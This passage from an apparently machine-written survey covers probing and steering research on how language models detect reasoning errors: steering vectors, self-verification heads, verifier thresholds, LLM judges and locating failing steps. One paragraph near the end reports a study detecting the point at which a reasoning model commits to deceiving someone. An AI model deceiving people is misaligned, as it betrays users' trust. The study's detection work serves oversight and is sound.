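Here q is a question and N is the number of questions. If each hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (3, 5) in the planted runs and (3, 1) in the normal ones, the vector would be (0, 4). A linear probe distinguished planted runs from normal ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.996 for all four models on both GSM8K and MATH-500.

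To interpret the vector, the researchers multiplied it by the matrix that turns the model's last hidden state into token scores. This method, called the logit lens, shows which tokens would score highest if the model used the vector directly for output. For Qwen3-4B at layer 29, the highest-scoring tokens included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually". For R1-32B at layer 57, they included "Wait", "however" and a Chinese phrase meaning "but actually".

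These words suggest disagreement with what came before, although the final answer about Janet contains none of them. The full lists are less clear than a few selected words suggest. Qwen3-4B's top ten include "that" and the fragment "oque", and its first and tenth scores are close, at 1.78 and 1.56.

### Steering with the vector

To steer a model, Phan and colleagues added the vector to its hidden states at one layer:

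**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

Setting α = 1 would move the average normal state to the average state of the planted runs, and a negative α moves states in the opposite direction. They chose the layer where the effects of positive and negative steering on accuracy differed most on GSM8K training problems. This was layer 21 for Qwen3-4B and layer 44 for R1-32B, both well before the layers whose vocabulary they reported.

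They then had the models find errors in ProcessBench solutions and in BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of step-by-step solutions to logic and arithmetic tasks, where each solution has at most one marked error. The table shows the F1 without steering and how many points it changed with steering.

| Model | ProcessBench | α = −1 | α = 1 | BIG-Bench Mistake | α = −1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
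| Qwen3-4B | 80.3 | −4.9 | +2.4 | 55.1 | −5.4 | +4.6 |
| R1-8B | 41.2 | −1.9 | +2.1 | 25.8 | −6.3 | +7.5 |
| R1-14B | 73.1 | −1.8 | +2.1 | 50.7 | −3.0 | +1.2 |
| R1-32B | 77.3 | −3.3 | +2.3 | 53.3 | −2.9 | +3.4 |

The effects are small but consistent, whereas the steering tried by Yuan and colleagues failed. In one ProcessBench problem, Gerald earns $30 a day and works an entire week, but the solution is based on five working days. R1-32B's output treated this as correct without steering, but with steering at α = 1 it included the objection that a week has seven days.

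When steered with α = 1, the models located about 5 percentage points more of the errors in ProcessBench, but they also tended to reject more correct solutions. Phan and colleagues saw this clearly in Qwen3-4B, though they describe the loss as insignificant. They suspect steering pushes the model to revise correct steps.

A critic that becomes more willing to report errors can gain a few points of F1 without getting better at distinguishing correct from incorrect reasoning. Suppose it locates 70% of errors and accepts 90% of error-free solutions, for an F1 of 78.8. If it then locates 75% and accepts 87%, its F1 rises to 80.6. The measured gains are close to this, so part of the improvement may come from a lower threshold for reporting errors. However, the critic must also identify the step that contains the error, which it can't do just by lowering its threshold.

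On GSM8K problems with planted errors, steering had a larger effect. Qwen3-4B answered 77% correctly without steering, almost 90% with α = 1 and slightly over 50% with α = −1. Adding "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop reasoning also helped, and positive steering improved the results further. In one problem, a child gets $5 a week for 8 weeks, and the planted error is 5 × 8 = 30. R1-32B checked its work after "Wait" and confirmed the wrong answer. With α = 1, it wrote that 5 × 8 is 40. The steering vector comes from silent recoveries, but here it led the model to state the correction. Every problem in this test contains an error, so the test doesn't penalize a model that doubts too much.

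As a comparison, the researchers steered with the input embedding of the word "wrong", the list of numbers that represents the word before the first layer. This produced small changes in no consistent direction. The comparison is weak because the middle layers may represent the same idea quite differently. It would be useful to also compare against random vectors of the same length.

The vector's effect also depended on the problems used to compute it. Phan and colleagues computed a second vector from MATH problems and tested both on the OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH parts of ProcessBench. With α = −1, the MATH vector lowered R1-32B's F1 by 27 points, compared with 2 for the GSM8K vector. The MATH vector raised this model's F1 by at most 5 points, so it is apparently much easier to make these models overlook errors than to make them find more.

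### Error detection or corrupted text

The critique vector contains every average difference between the two kinds of run, not only error detection. The planted runs also begin with text by GPT-5, which the normal runs lack. That text can affect the wording of the final answer. R1-32B's normal answer lists the eggs Janet "consumed", whereas its answer after the planted trace lists the eggs she "used", the verb in GPT-5's text. On GSM8K, the probe separated the two kinds of run well from the earliest layers, which also suggests simple differences in wording contribute. A better comparison would give the model the same GPT-5 text with the correct sum, 3 + 4 = 7.

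Phan and colleagues address this objection in an appendix with two tests. In the first, they applied their probe to runs in which the planted error led to a wrong final answer. A probe that detects only corrupted text should classify nearly all of these runs as recoveries, and one that detects only successful critique should classify almost none of them as recoveries. The probe classified 64% to 68% of them as recoveries, compared with about 99% or more of the real recoveries.

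The probe separates recoveries from normal runs almost perfectly, but it also classifies 64% to 68% of the failures as recoveries, so much of its signal probably comes from the planted text. The remaining third of the failures shows that the probe also responds to something else. The researchers conclude that the probe detects critique because they consider 64% to 68% close to the 50% expected from guessing, but 50% is the wrong comparison for a probe that is not guessing. When the question was hidden, the share of failures classified as recoveries fell to 46% for R1-14B and 34% for R1-32B.

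The second test used a new probe trained to separate recoveries from failures, so both groups contained planted errors. Its AUROC was 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.86 to 0.96 on MATH-500. The planted text therefore can't be the only signal, but the final answers now differ in content. For example, a recovery might contain 3 + 4 = 7 and $18, while a failure might contain 3 + 4 = 6 and $20. Because the probe averages over the whole answer, it could be detecting that the answer is right, or that it contradicts the trace, after the model has already written the correction. Reading the hidden state just before the final answer begins would show whether the signal is present before the model writes the correction.

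The steering results show that the vector can influence what a model reports about errors, regardless of what the probe detects, but not that it causes the silent recoveries. A vector that represents "the text above contains a mistake" could make a model report more errors even if the model normally recovers by redoing the sum.

### An error signal at the wrong number

In an informal weekend experiment described in a forum post, a researcher looked for a signal at the error itself. The researcher cut off R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's solutions to MATH problems about halfway through, changed the last number before each cut, and measured how much the change raised the model's scores for words such as "Wait", "But" and "Actually" as the next token. Of about 49,000 pairs of clean and altered solutions, the researcher kept the roughly 21,000 in which these scores clearly rose.

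The difference between the average hidden states at layer 20 gave a direction that accounted for most of the rise. Holding the model's states at a high value along this direction made it correct itself when nothing was wrong, while a low value made it ignore real mistakes. The states moved along this direction at the altered number, before the model had written any correction, so the signal cannot come from a corrected sum in the text. It could still reflect surprise at an arbitrary number.

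The researcher also looked at unaltered solutions, in which any errors were the model's own. The signal in this sample was strongest at a clear mistake that the model neither corrected nor acknowledged. The planted-error experiments cannot provide such a natural example. But this is one example from a small sample, and the researcher did not measure how often the signal misses errors or appears where there is none. The researcher also kept only pairs in which the altered number made "Wait" and similar words more likely, which selected errors that the model was already more likely to recheck.

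### Three attention heads for self-verification

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, identified components that one model needs to check its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on a number puzzle called CountDown. For example, the model has to combine 20, 14 and 40 to reach 28. It labels each combination it tries, writing "(not 28)" after the failures and "(this works)" after 40 × 14 / 20. A linear probe predicted this label with over 90% accuracy in most layers.

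The target number is in the prompt, so the model can check an attempt by comparing two numbers. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads that directed at least 10% of their attention to the target when an attempt was correct, and found 33 among the model's 576. To narrow these down, they scored each head by how strongly its weights would activate later components that promote words such as "success".

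Lee and colleagues then switched off attention heads in 300 cases in which the model had originally found and confirmed a solution. Switching off all 33, or just three in layer 17, stopped the model from confirming its solution in nearly every case. Instead, it labelled correct solutions as failures and kept searching. Random sets of the same sizes served as controls. Other ways of ranking the heads produced other sets that also stopped confirmation, most of them with 6 to 17 heads, so Lee and colleagues describe the three heads as a critical component rather than the full circuit.

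Without these heads, the model fails to recognise right answers, so the experiment does not show that they are needed to notice wrong ones. The heads also depend on a target in the prompt. They resemble the consistency heads of Bertolazzi and colleagues, which compare two numbers in the text, and they could not by themselves detect that 3 + 4 = 6 is wrong. Lee and colleagues point out that many tasks require a model to check its work against general knowledge instead, which may involve other components.

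The result was also less clear in R1-14B, one of the models that Phan and colleagues tested. Lee and colleagues showed it five solved puzzles and had it work in the same format. They had to switch off 351 of its 1,920 heads, and even then the model usually recovered. It labelled a correct solution as a failure, then wrote "Wait" and accepted the solution.

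## Verifiers that approve every conclusion

Lee and colleagues made a model reject correct solutions by switching off a few of its attention heads. Qwen3-0.6B accepts invalid conclusions without any intervention. Villuri and colleagues asked it 1,200 times whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions were invalid, but the model answered YES every time. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

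Most of the information that the probe found is also in the scores that the model uses to choose between YES and NO. Villuri and colleagues therefore argue that the model's main fault is a badly placed cutoff between the two answers. Their evidence is strong on their logic problems but weaker on a second task, and other studies have found wrong verdicts that no cutoff could correct.

### A true conclusion and its foil

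The problems come from a collection that Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Geometry of Reasoning*. It has 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics, which gives 600 problems in English. One problem about the weather has these premises:

- If moisture converges over the city, thunderclouds develop.
- If thunderclouds develop, heavy rain occurs.
- If a cold front passes a place, temperatures drop there.
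- A cold front is passing the airport.
- Moisture is converging over the city.

A foil is an invalid conclusion that differs from the true one by a single edit. In one problem, the true conclusion is that heavy rain occurs and temperatures drop at the airport, and the foil is that heavy rain occurs and temperatures do not drop there. The edit reverses a statement in this way in 527 of the 600 foils. Others swap two things. In a software problem, the true conclusion is that the application builds successfully and the module is marked as tested, and the foil is that the module builds successfully and the application is marked as tested.

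Each problem appears once with its true conclusion and once with its foil, and the model has to reply with one word, so a model that always answers YES is right exactly half the time. Qwen3-0.6B approved another 503 foils that a program made with fixed rules, and changing the order of the two options made no difference.

### From the hidden states to the answer

Villuri and colleagues tested the probe only on logical structures that they had left out of its training. At layer 18, its AUROC was 0.964. The AUROC was at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and levelled off at about 0.95 from layer 16. In Goel and colleagues' planted-error experiment, most of the signal was present after one layer, which suggested a superficial cue. The slower rise in Villuri and colleagues' experiment would be expected if the model had to combine the premises first.

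The next place to look is the answer margin. If **h** is the model's final hidden state and **u** is the difference between its output weights for YES and for NO, the margin is

m = **u** · **h**.

The model answers YES when the margin m is above zero and NO when it is below. The margin has an AUROC of 0.887 without a probe or any training. The answers have an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance, because they are all the same. The margin's gain over chance is about 83% of the probe's.

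The loss happens because all 1,200 margins were positive. Their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, which Villuri and colleagues call the threshold offset. For a small example with made-up numbers, suppose the margins for eight conclusions are:

- Valid: 3.9, 3.5, 3.4 and 2.8
- Invalid: 3.1, 2.6, 2.2 and 1.9

The average margin is 2.925 and the standard deviation is 0.636, so the offset is 2.925 / 0.636 = 4.6. The model answers YES to all eight conclusions and gets four right. Yet the valid conclusion has the larger margin in 15 of the 16 pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion. If the model answered YES only when the margin was above 2.93, it would get six of the eight right. It would wrongly reject the valid conclusion at 2.8 and approve the invalid one at 3.1.

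### One fitted number and four worked examples

Villuri and colleagues fitted a cutoff of 2.93 to the real margins. They fitted it on 29 structures at a time and applied it to the one left out, and it hardly changed whichever structure that was. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0% without any change to the model's weights or its ranking of the conclusions.

Using the median margin as the cutoff worked equally well and needs no labelled examples. But it relies on half of the conclusions being valid, which is rarely the case in real reasoning. If 5% of a solution's steps were wrong, a cutoff at the median would reject at least 47% of the correct steps. Another method, which estimates the model's bias by running the prompt with meaningless placeholder text, reached only 55.9%.

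Showing the model four worked examples before each question had almost the same effect as the fitted cutoff. Villuri and colleagues compared the margins for the same 1,120 questions with and without the examples. With the examples, the offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, so about half of the margins were negative, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUROC of the margins rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples therefore seem to have mainly made the model more likely to answer NO, and to have done little to help it tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Unlike a new cutoff, the examples also changed the order of the margins, and the correlation between the two orders was 0.79.

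Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering raised its accuracy on this task to 90.2%. The probe, which read the hidden states from the immediate answer, was no more accurate, at 89.8%. The reasoning may have added new computation rather than revealing a conclusion the model had already reached.

### How wording moves the cutoff

If the offset causes the wrong answers, accuracy should fall whenever a prompt increases it. Villuri and colleagues tested this with five models, three wordings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations whose labels had an ordinary meaning, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93). When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, the models did no better than guessing. The AUROC of the margins varied much less than accuracy did. Depending on the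 wording, the same model could answer YES to everything or NO to everything.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found similar biases with different logic questions, such as whether something that might happen will probably happen. They tested 29 models, mostly without letting them reason first. On plainly worded questions, Qwen3-0.6B accepted 99.7% of valid inferences but rejected only 3.0% of invalid ones. Qwen3-4B gave nearly equal numbers of YES and NO answers in Villuri and colleagues' test, but here it leaned heavily towards NO, accepting 46.7% of valid inferences and rejecting 98.6% of invalid ones. Hasan and colleagues scored answers, not margins, so their results show how common the biases are but not how many a better cutoff would fix.

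In these models, the offset toward YES seems to come from the original training on text rather than from preference training, which rewards models for replies that people like. Qwen3-0.6B already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before preference training. The offset also seems to shrink with size, since the untuned Qwen3-4B had almost none.

### Three diagnoses

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might carry no information about validity. Comparing the margin's AUROC with a probe's shows which reason applies.

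| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | A new cutoff or a few worked examples |
| Misdirected readout | Near 0.5 | High | A method that uses the hidden states |
| Nothing computed | Low | Low | Neither |

When a verifier has a misdirected readout, its hidden states separate valid from invalid conclusions along some direction, but the direction **u** that produces the answer doesn't capture this difference. Showing that the hidden states lack the information altogether is hard, because a linear probe can miss information that is present in another form.

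A model can have more than one of these problems. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart along the direction the model uses for its answer, and 2.28 apart along the probe's direction. The readout is therefore somewhat misdirected, but the threshold is the main problem. In Qwen3-4B, the two distances were equal.

The scheme does not cover reversed verdicts. When Qwen3-4B had to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not, the AUROC of its margins fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. The model ranked almost every invalid conclusion above the valid ones, and no cutoff could raise its accuracy much above 50%. Villuri and colleagues attribute this to the link between the verdict and the arbitrary letter.

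*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found reversals with ordinary questions too. Six open-weight models and their post-trained versions judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers often ranked them in the wrong order. Laubrock points out that a bias towards one answer cannot reverse the order, because it shifts every case equally. Classifiers that only counted short word sequences also separated the texts well, so the probes may have detected features of style that the models had never connected with authorship.

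Instructions can also lead a model to the wrong verdict. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked models with 7 to 14 billion parameters whether their own answers to mathematics and knowledge questions were correct. They then changed what the reply meant, for example by asking whether the answer was incorrect, or by making "No" stand for "correct". Across four such changes, the AUROC of the models' verdicts averaged 0.66, while probes trained separately for each version averaged 0.81.

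A probe trained on the ordinary question also did badly under the new instructions, with an average of 0.69. Jang and colleagues compared the hidden states for the same answer under different instructions and found that they differed mostly along a few directions, typically about eight. Removing these directions from the ordinary probe raised its average to 0.79. The hidden states therefore still contained the information under the new instructions, although some of it may have been about how hard the question was, since the models judged only one answer per question.

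Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, also favour the explanation that a model encodes the right answer but draws on the wrong internal direction when choosing. They trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose, and the two relied on increasingly different directions in later layers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe was more accurate than the model by 21.3 percentage points on TruthfulQA, by 2.5 on GSM8K with answer options, and by almost nothing on school and university science questions. They trained the probes on labelled questions from each benchmark, so a probe could gain a lot on TruthfulQA by learning that options that sound like popular beliefs are usually wrong.

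### Larger models

On the logic problems, the probe's advantage over the margin almost disappears as the models grow.

| Measurement | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
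| Accuracy with a fitted cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model was less accurate than the 4B model in free replies, mostly because 113 of its 1,200 replies did not follow the format and contained neither YES nor NO. Its lower accuracy is therefore not good evidence that it reasons less well.

For the 8B model, the 95% interval for the probe's advantage only just excludes zero. For the 4B model, the probe was right 95.0% of the time and the model 93.2%. The probe was right on 52 of the 82 questions (63.4%) that the model got wrong, but its overall accuracy means it must also have been wrong on about 30 questions that the model got right. Such a probe could be useful as a second opinion, but it does not reliably show what the model knows.

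### Plausible conclusions and a walking ant

A conclusion can look wrong even without its premises. Most of the foils contain a negation, and a statement that a cold front did not lower the temperature may seem implausible whatever the premises are. To measure this effect, Villuri and colleagues trained new probes with the premises removed or replaced by those of another problem. The AUROC was 0.817 without premises and 0.828 with the wrong ones, compared with 0.962 with the right ones. Much of the probe's success therefore does not depend on whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

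Including the premises helped most with foils that swapped the roles of two things without changing the words, raising the AUROC from 0.592 to 0.915. For negated conclusions, the AUROC was already 0.933 without the premises. The probe detects something about logical validity, but the overall figure of 0.96 is high largely because of the most common kind of foil. The margin may also partly reflect plausibility.

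A second task removes this cue. An ant starts at (0, 0) and moves, for example, 3 units left and 2 units up. The true conclusion is that it ends at (−3, 2), and the foil gives another position, such as (1, −1). Every foil is the true end of some other path, so no position is more plausible than another. A probe given only the conclusion scored 0.500.

Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to everything. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both near chance, so there was little signal to find. Villuri and colleagues interpret this as the model not having computed the answer. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70.

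The threshold explanation fits the short-path result less well than it fits the results on the logic problems. With an AUROC of 0.59, even the best cutoff would probably leave accuracy below 60%. The probe's advantage of 0.12 is also larger than on the logic problems, so a misdirected readout accounts for more of the loss here. The slightly larger Qwen3-1.7B had results closer to those on the logic problems. Its margins had an AUROC of 0.80 on the ant task, and a new cutoff raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

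### Written conclusions and other limits

When Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusion themselves, the probes did no better than ten features of the visible text. With labels from two AI judges, these features had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for the probes. With labels from keyword matching, the two were about equal (0.87 and 0.86). Before the model had written anything, four measures of the problem's difficulty beat every probe. The hidden states may still contain information of their own about errors, but this experiment could not reveal it.

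The evidence for the threshold explanation comes from synthetic problems in English, models with at most 8 billion parameters, and one-word verdicts. In a written critique, a model expresses its acceptance of a step through many word choices, so there is no single margin to adjust. Changing the cutoff also cannot help if the relevant result never reaches the verdict, as in Bertolazzi and colleagues' circuit account of missed arithmetic errors.

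Verifiers of full solutions often lean towards approval too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such verifiers, cites a test on MATH-500 in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Another verifier in the review had the opposite bias, accepting 2.0% of wrong solutions and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), models accept more wrong solutions when these resemble what they would have written themselves. A cutoff fitted to reduce a verifier's bias on one author's solutions could therefore be wrong for another's.

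### Judges that prefer the worse answer

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied a more realistic kind of verdict, in which a language model acts as a judge and says which of two answers to a question is better. The study covers 64 open-weight models with 0.36 to 405 billion parameters, 50 of which were in the main comparison. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is actually worse, the judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time. A probe on the same judges' hidden states agreed with them 84.6% of the time.

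Many judges favour whichever answer comes first, a bias much like a wrong threshold. Mukherjee and Sitaram cancelled this bias by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the scores. On the easy part of another benchmark, RewardBench, this raised accuracy from 69.0% to 81.5%. On LLMBar it lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%, because the bias towards the first answer had partly hidden a preference for longer ones. A wrong threshold therefore cannot explain the LLMBar result.

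The probe may itself have learned a shortcut, such as preferring shorter answers. On LLMBar the shorter answer is usually the better one, and a classifier using only length is 80% accurate. After the researchers statistically removed length, position and other surface features from the hidden states, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The hidden states therefore still contained some information about quality, unless the probe was using surface features that the researchers had not measured.

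The table shows accuracy on all eight benchmarks, with the verdicts averaged over both orders.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
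| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The probe gains about 10 percentage points on average. Mukherjee and Sitaram emphasise a gain of 11.7 points, which comes from comparing a simpler probe with verdicts from a single order. The simpler probe gains 7 points over the averaged verdicts.

The gain was largest on the benchmarks where length best predicted the human label. The researchers conclude that surface features mislead the judges in these cases, so hidden states are worth reading. But a probe trained on a benchmark's own labels can also exploit length most easily in these cases. Probes trained on the other benchmarks beat the judges' verdict on only one of the eight. There was no gain on HH-RLHF, on two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time, or on JudgeBench, where judging its questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding comes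 closest to checking a solution.

Mukherjee and Sitaram then ran 41 of the judges on the same pair of answers in the opposite order and copied hidden states from that run into the original one. In a typical judge, this began to change the verdict 58% of the way through the layers, but the verdict became readable through the model's own output weights only 91% of the way through. Switching off a small set of attention heads reduced the bias towards one position by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads.

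These tests show that the middle layers influence the verdict, but not that the judges use the information the probe finds. Mukherjee and Sitaram treat these as separate claims, and they found no relation between how early a judge's verdict could be changed and how much its probe gained. They also removed the direction that encodes length, which eliminated the judges' preference for longer answers but did not improve their agreement with human labels. This suggests that the preference was not the only thing keeping the judges from using what they encode about quality.

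## Attempts to locate the step where reasoning fails

Subhnil and colleagues used probes to look for the step where reasoning went wrong, which a single verdict on a long solution does not show. They had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B attempt hard mathematics problems in thinking mode. The probes predicted wrong answers fairly well, but no single probe found the failing step more often than a simple rule based on trace length.

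### Three kinds of failed trace

To define the failing step, Subhnil and colleagues ran rollouts from many points in each wrong trace and estimated the chance of still solving the problem from each one. The points were the start of the trace, the first two steps and every second step after that.

The estimates can fall to zero and rise again, either because the model corrects itself or because a few rollouts happen to fail. The definition therefore uses the best chance at step t or at any later step of the trace:

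V\*ₜ = max(p̂ₜ, p̂ₜ₊₁, …, p̂_T)

The failing step is the first one at which V\* is 0.1 or less, so one success in 16 rollouts counts as no real chance of recovery. The table shows three made-up wrong traces with 8 rollouts at each step. Step 0 is the problem before any reasoning.

| Trace | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never solvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
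| Solvable throughout | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Lost at one step | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| V\* for the lost trace | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

In the lost trace, all 8 rollouts fail after step 2, but 3 of 8 succeed after step 3, so the model could still recover. Every rollout fails from step 4 on, so step 4 is the step of no recovery. Subhnil and colleagues call a lost trace a "PIT". They call a trace a "capability gap" if it was never solvable and a "near miss" if it stayed solvable throughout.

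Capability gaps made up 56% of the wrong traces for the 4B model and 53% for the 8B model. Lost traces made up 39% and 38%, and near misses made up 5% and 9%. Some capability gaps may be problems that the model can solve only with a longer trace, because each rollout had to finish within 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could run to about 16,000.

The three kinds of failure call for different responses. A new attempt can rescue a near miss or a lost trace, but it is unlikely to help with a capability gap. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) also separates failures that more attempts can fix from those that persist, by comparing statistics of several failed attempts without reading the text or the model's hidden states.

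### Failures that a correctness probe misses

The main probe in Subhnil and colleagues' study predicts whether a trace's final answer is right. Its AUROC is 0.81, only slightly above the text baseline's 0.77 to 0.78. The researchers counted a wrong trace as missed if the probe's estimated probability of a right answer was 0.5 or more at the last step.

| Kind of failure | Missed, Qwen3-4B | Missed, Qwen3-8B |
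|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |
| Lost trace | 71% | 81% |

The high miss rates result partly from the cutoff. About 83% of the 8B model's traces were right, so a well-calibrated probe should give most traces a score above 0.5, including many of the wrong ones. A cutoff of 0.8 would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

The difference between lost traces and near misses does not depend on the cutoff. In pairs of one lost trace and one near miss, the probe gave the lost trace the higher chance of being right 76% of the time for the 8B model and 67% for the 4B model. Lost traces might be shorter or come from easier problems, so the researchers adjusted for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the best chance of success at step 0. The probe still missed lost traces more often than near misses, by 12.5 percentage points at 8B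 but only 3.7 at 4B, which is below the 8-point minimum the researchers had set in advance.

This kind of correctness probe is therefore least useful when the model is consistently wrong. It more often flags traces whose errors a few more samples might have fixed.

### Two probes with opposite rankings

Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same hidden states. For correct traces, its target was still the correctness of the final answer, but for wrong traces it was the share of successful rollouts at each step. This probe usually scored near misses above lost traces, ranking the lost trace higher only 36% of the time for the 4B model and 40% for the 8B model.

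The second probe's ranking probably results from its training. By definition, a near miss still has a chance of success above 0.1 at the last tested step, and a lost trace does not, so training raises the scores of near misses. The first probe's training did not do this, because both kinds of trace were labeled "wrong".

The first probe's ranking may reflect how settled the model is on an answer. Nearly all continuations of a lost trace end in a wrong answer, perhaps often the same one, and the model's hidden states may resemble those at the end of a correct solution. Continuations of a near miss still vary in outcome. A probe that partly detects whether the model has settled on an answer would then favour lost traces. This explanation would fit Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks commitment to an answer more closely than correctness, but nobody has tested it on these traces.

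A probe's score estimates whatever its training labels measured. One of the two probes was trained to predict whether the answer is right, and the other to predict whether another continuation would succeed. The same hidden states can help predict both. The two probes rank the traces differently, so their scores cannot both be direct readouts of a single internal assessment of the model's work.

The labels may not be the only cause of the reversal. The second probe also could use later steps when scoring earlier ones, gave the steps different weights and was trained for a different length of time. Subhnil and colleagues did not test these differences separately. Training the first probe's design on the second probe's labels would show how much the labels matter.

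The first probe hardly distinguished capability gaps from lost traces. A separate classifier distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.72 at 8B and 0.67 at 4B, which was 0.055 and 0.049 above the best baseline without hidden states. It used transcoders, which approximate a model's MLP blocks with a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It did worse than the baseline when it used the hidden states directly. Transcoder features are computed from hidden states, so the hidden states contained the information, but in a form that this classifier could not easily use.

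### Searching for the step of no recovery

Steps of no recovery tend to come late. The median position was 70% of the way through a trace at 4B and 75% at 8B. A good guess therefore needs only the number of steps L:

t = round(f × (L − 1))

With f = 0.75, the rule predicts step 15 in a trace with 21 steps. Subhnil and colleagues fitted f on other problems and counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps of the labelled one, so this prediction would count as correct if the labelled step were anywhere from 13 to 17.

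They then trained a probe to identify the step of no recovery from the hidden states of the whole finished trace. On 2,289 lost traces from new problems, the probe was right 46.3% of the time on average, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. It was never more accurate than the rule in ten training runs, which used five random starts for each of two weightings of a secondary training objective. In another test, which separated the training problems more carefully, it was less accurate than the rule in all five runs.

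Averaging the five probes for each weighting helped a little. One average beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0), and the other beat it by 1.7 points, with an interval that includes zero. The hidden states may therefore contain some information beyond length, but the evidence is weak.

At the 8B scale, the researchers tested only a probe that predicts the chance of success at each step, and they used its predictions to locate the step of no recovery. This method was right 42.9% of the time, against 50.3% for the length rule, and was less accurate in every run. The probe's predictions also had a larger average error than always predicting zero, but this comparison is somewhat unfair because the probe was trained to predict the mean, which doesn't always give the smallest average error. If the true rates are 0, 0 and 0.6, predicting their mean of 0.2 every time gives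 an average error of 0.27, while predicting zero gives 0.2.

When a trace became unrecoverable, the ordinary correctness probe predicted almost the same chance of a right answer as at other steps at a similar position in the trace. The prediction was 0.005 lower for the 8B model, with no clear difference for the 4B model.

### Noisy labels and misplaced readings

The labels may be too noisy for any probe to do well. If the true chance of success from a step is 0.2, 8 independent rollouts will all fail about 17% of the time, and 4 will all fail about 41% of the time. An unlucky set of rollouts can move the step of no recovery earlier. A smaller collection of traces, with 4 to 8 rollouts per tested step, overlapped with the main one. In the smaller collection, 815 of the shared traces were labelled as lost, but 84 of those had a different label in the main collection, mostly capability gap.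 Subhnil and colleagues do not know how well a perfect predictor would score against such labels.

The researchers also took readings up to 512 tokens too early. To process traces of different lengths together, they added filler tokens to the front of the shorter ones but did not adjust the saved positions. They did not repeat the tests with corrected positions. They believe the noisy labels did more damage, since the averaged probes found some information beyond length.

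Rollouts can find the step without a probe, but they take more compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses a binary search. If any rollout from the middle of a solution succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. A solution with 32 steps needs about 5 sets of rollouts instead of 32. A similar search by Subhnil and colleagues came within two steps of the label for 80.4% of lost traces, testing 6.6 points per trace. However, it used the same stored rollouts that had defined the labels, so this figure cannot be compared with the probes' scores.

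*The Point of No Return* (2026) had more success using internal signals to find a different kind of turning point, the sentence at which a reasoning model becomes committed to deceiving someone. It draws on 94.1 million continuations, roughly 64 for each of about 1.46 million sentences. Features based on the model's attention predicted the commitment point in new scenarios, while cues in the wording transferred poorly. This suggests that models can have usable internal signs of a turning point, although commitment to a deception may be easier to detect than the step where a proof goes wrong.

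### The first wrong step and the step of no recovery

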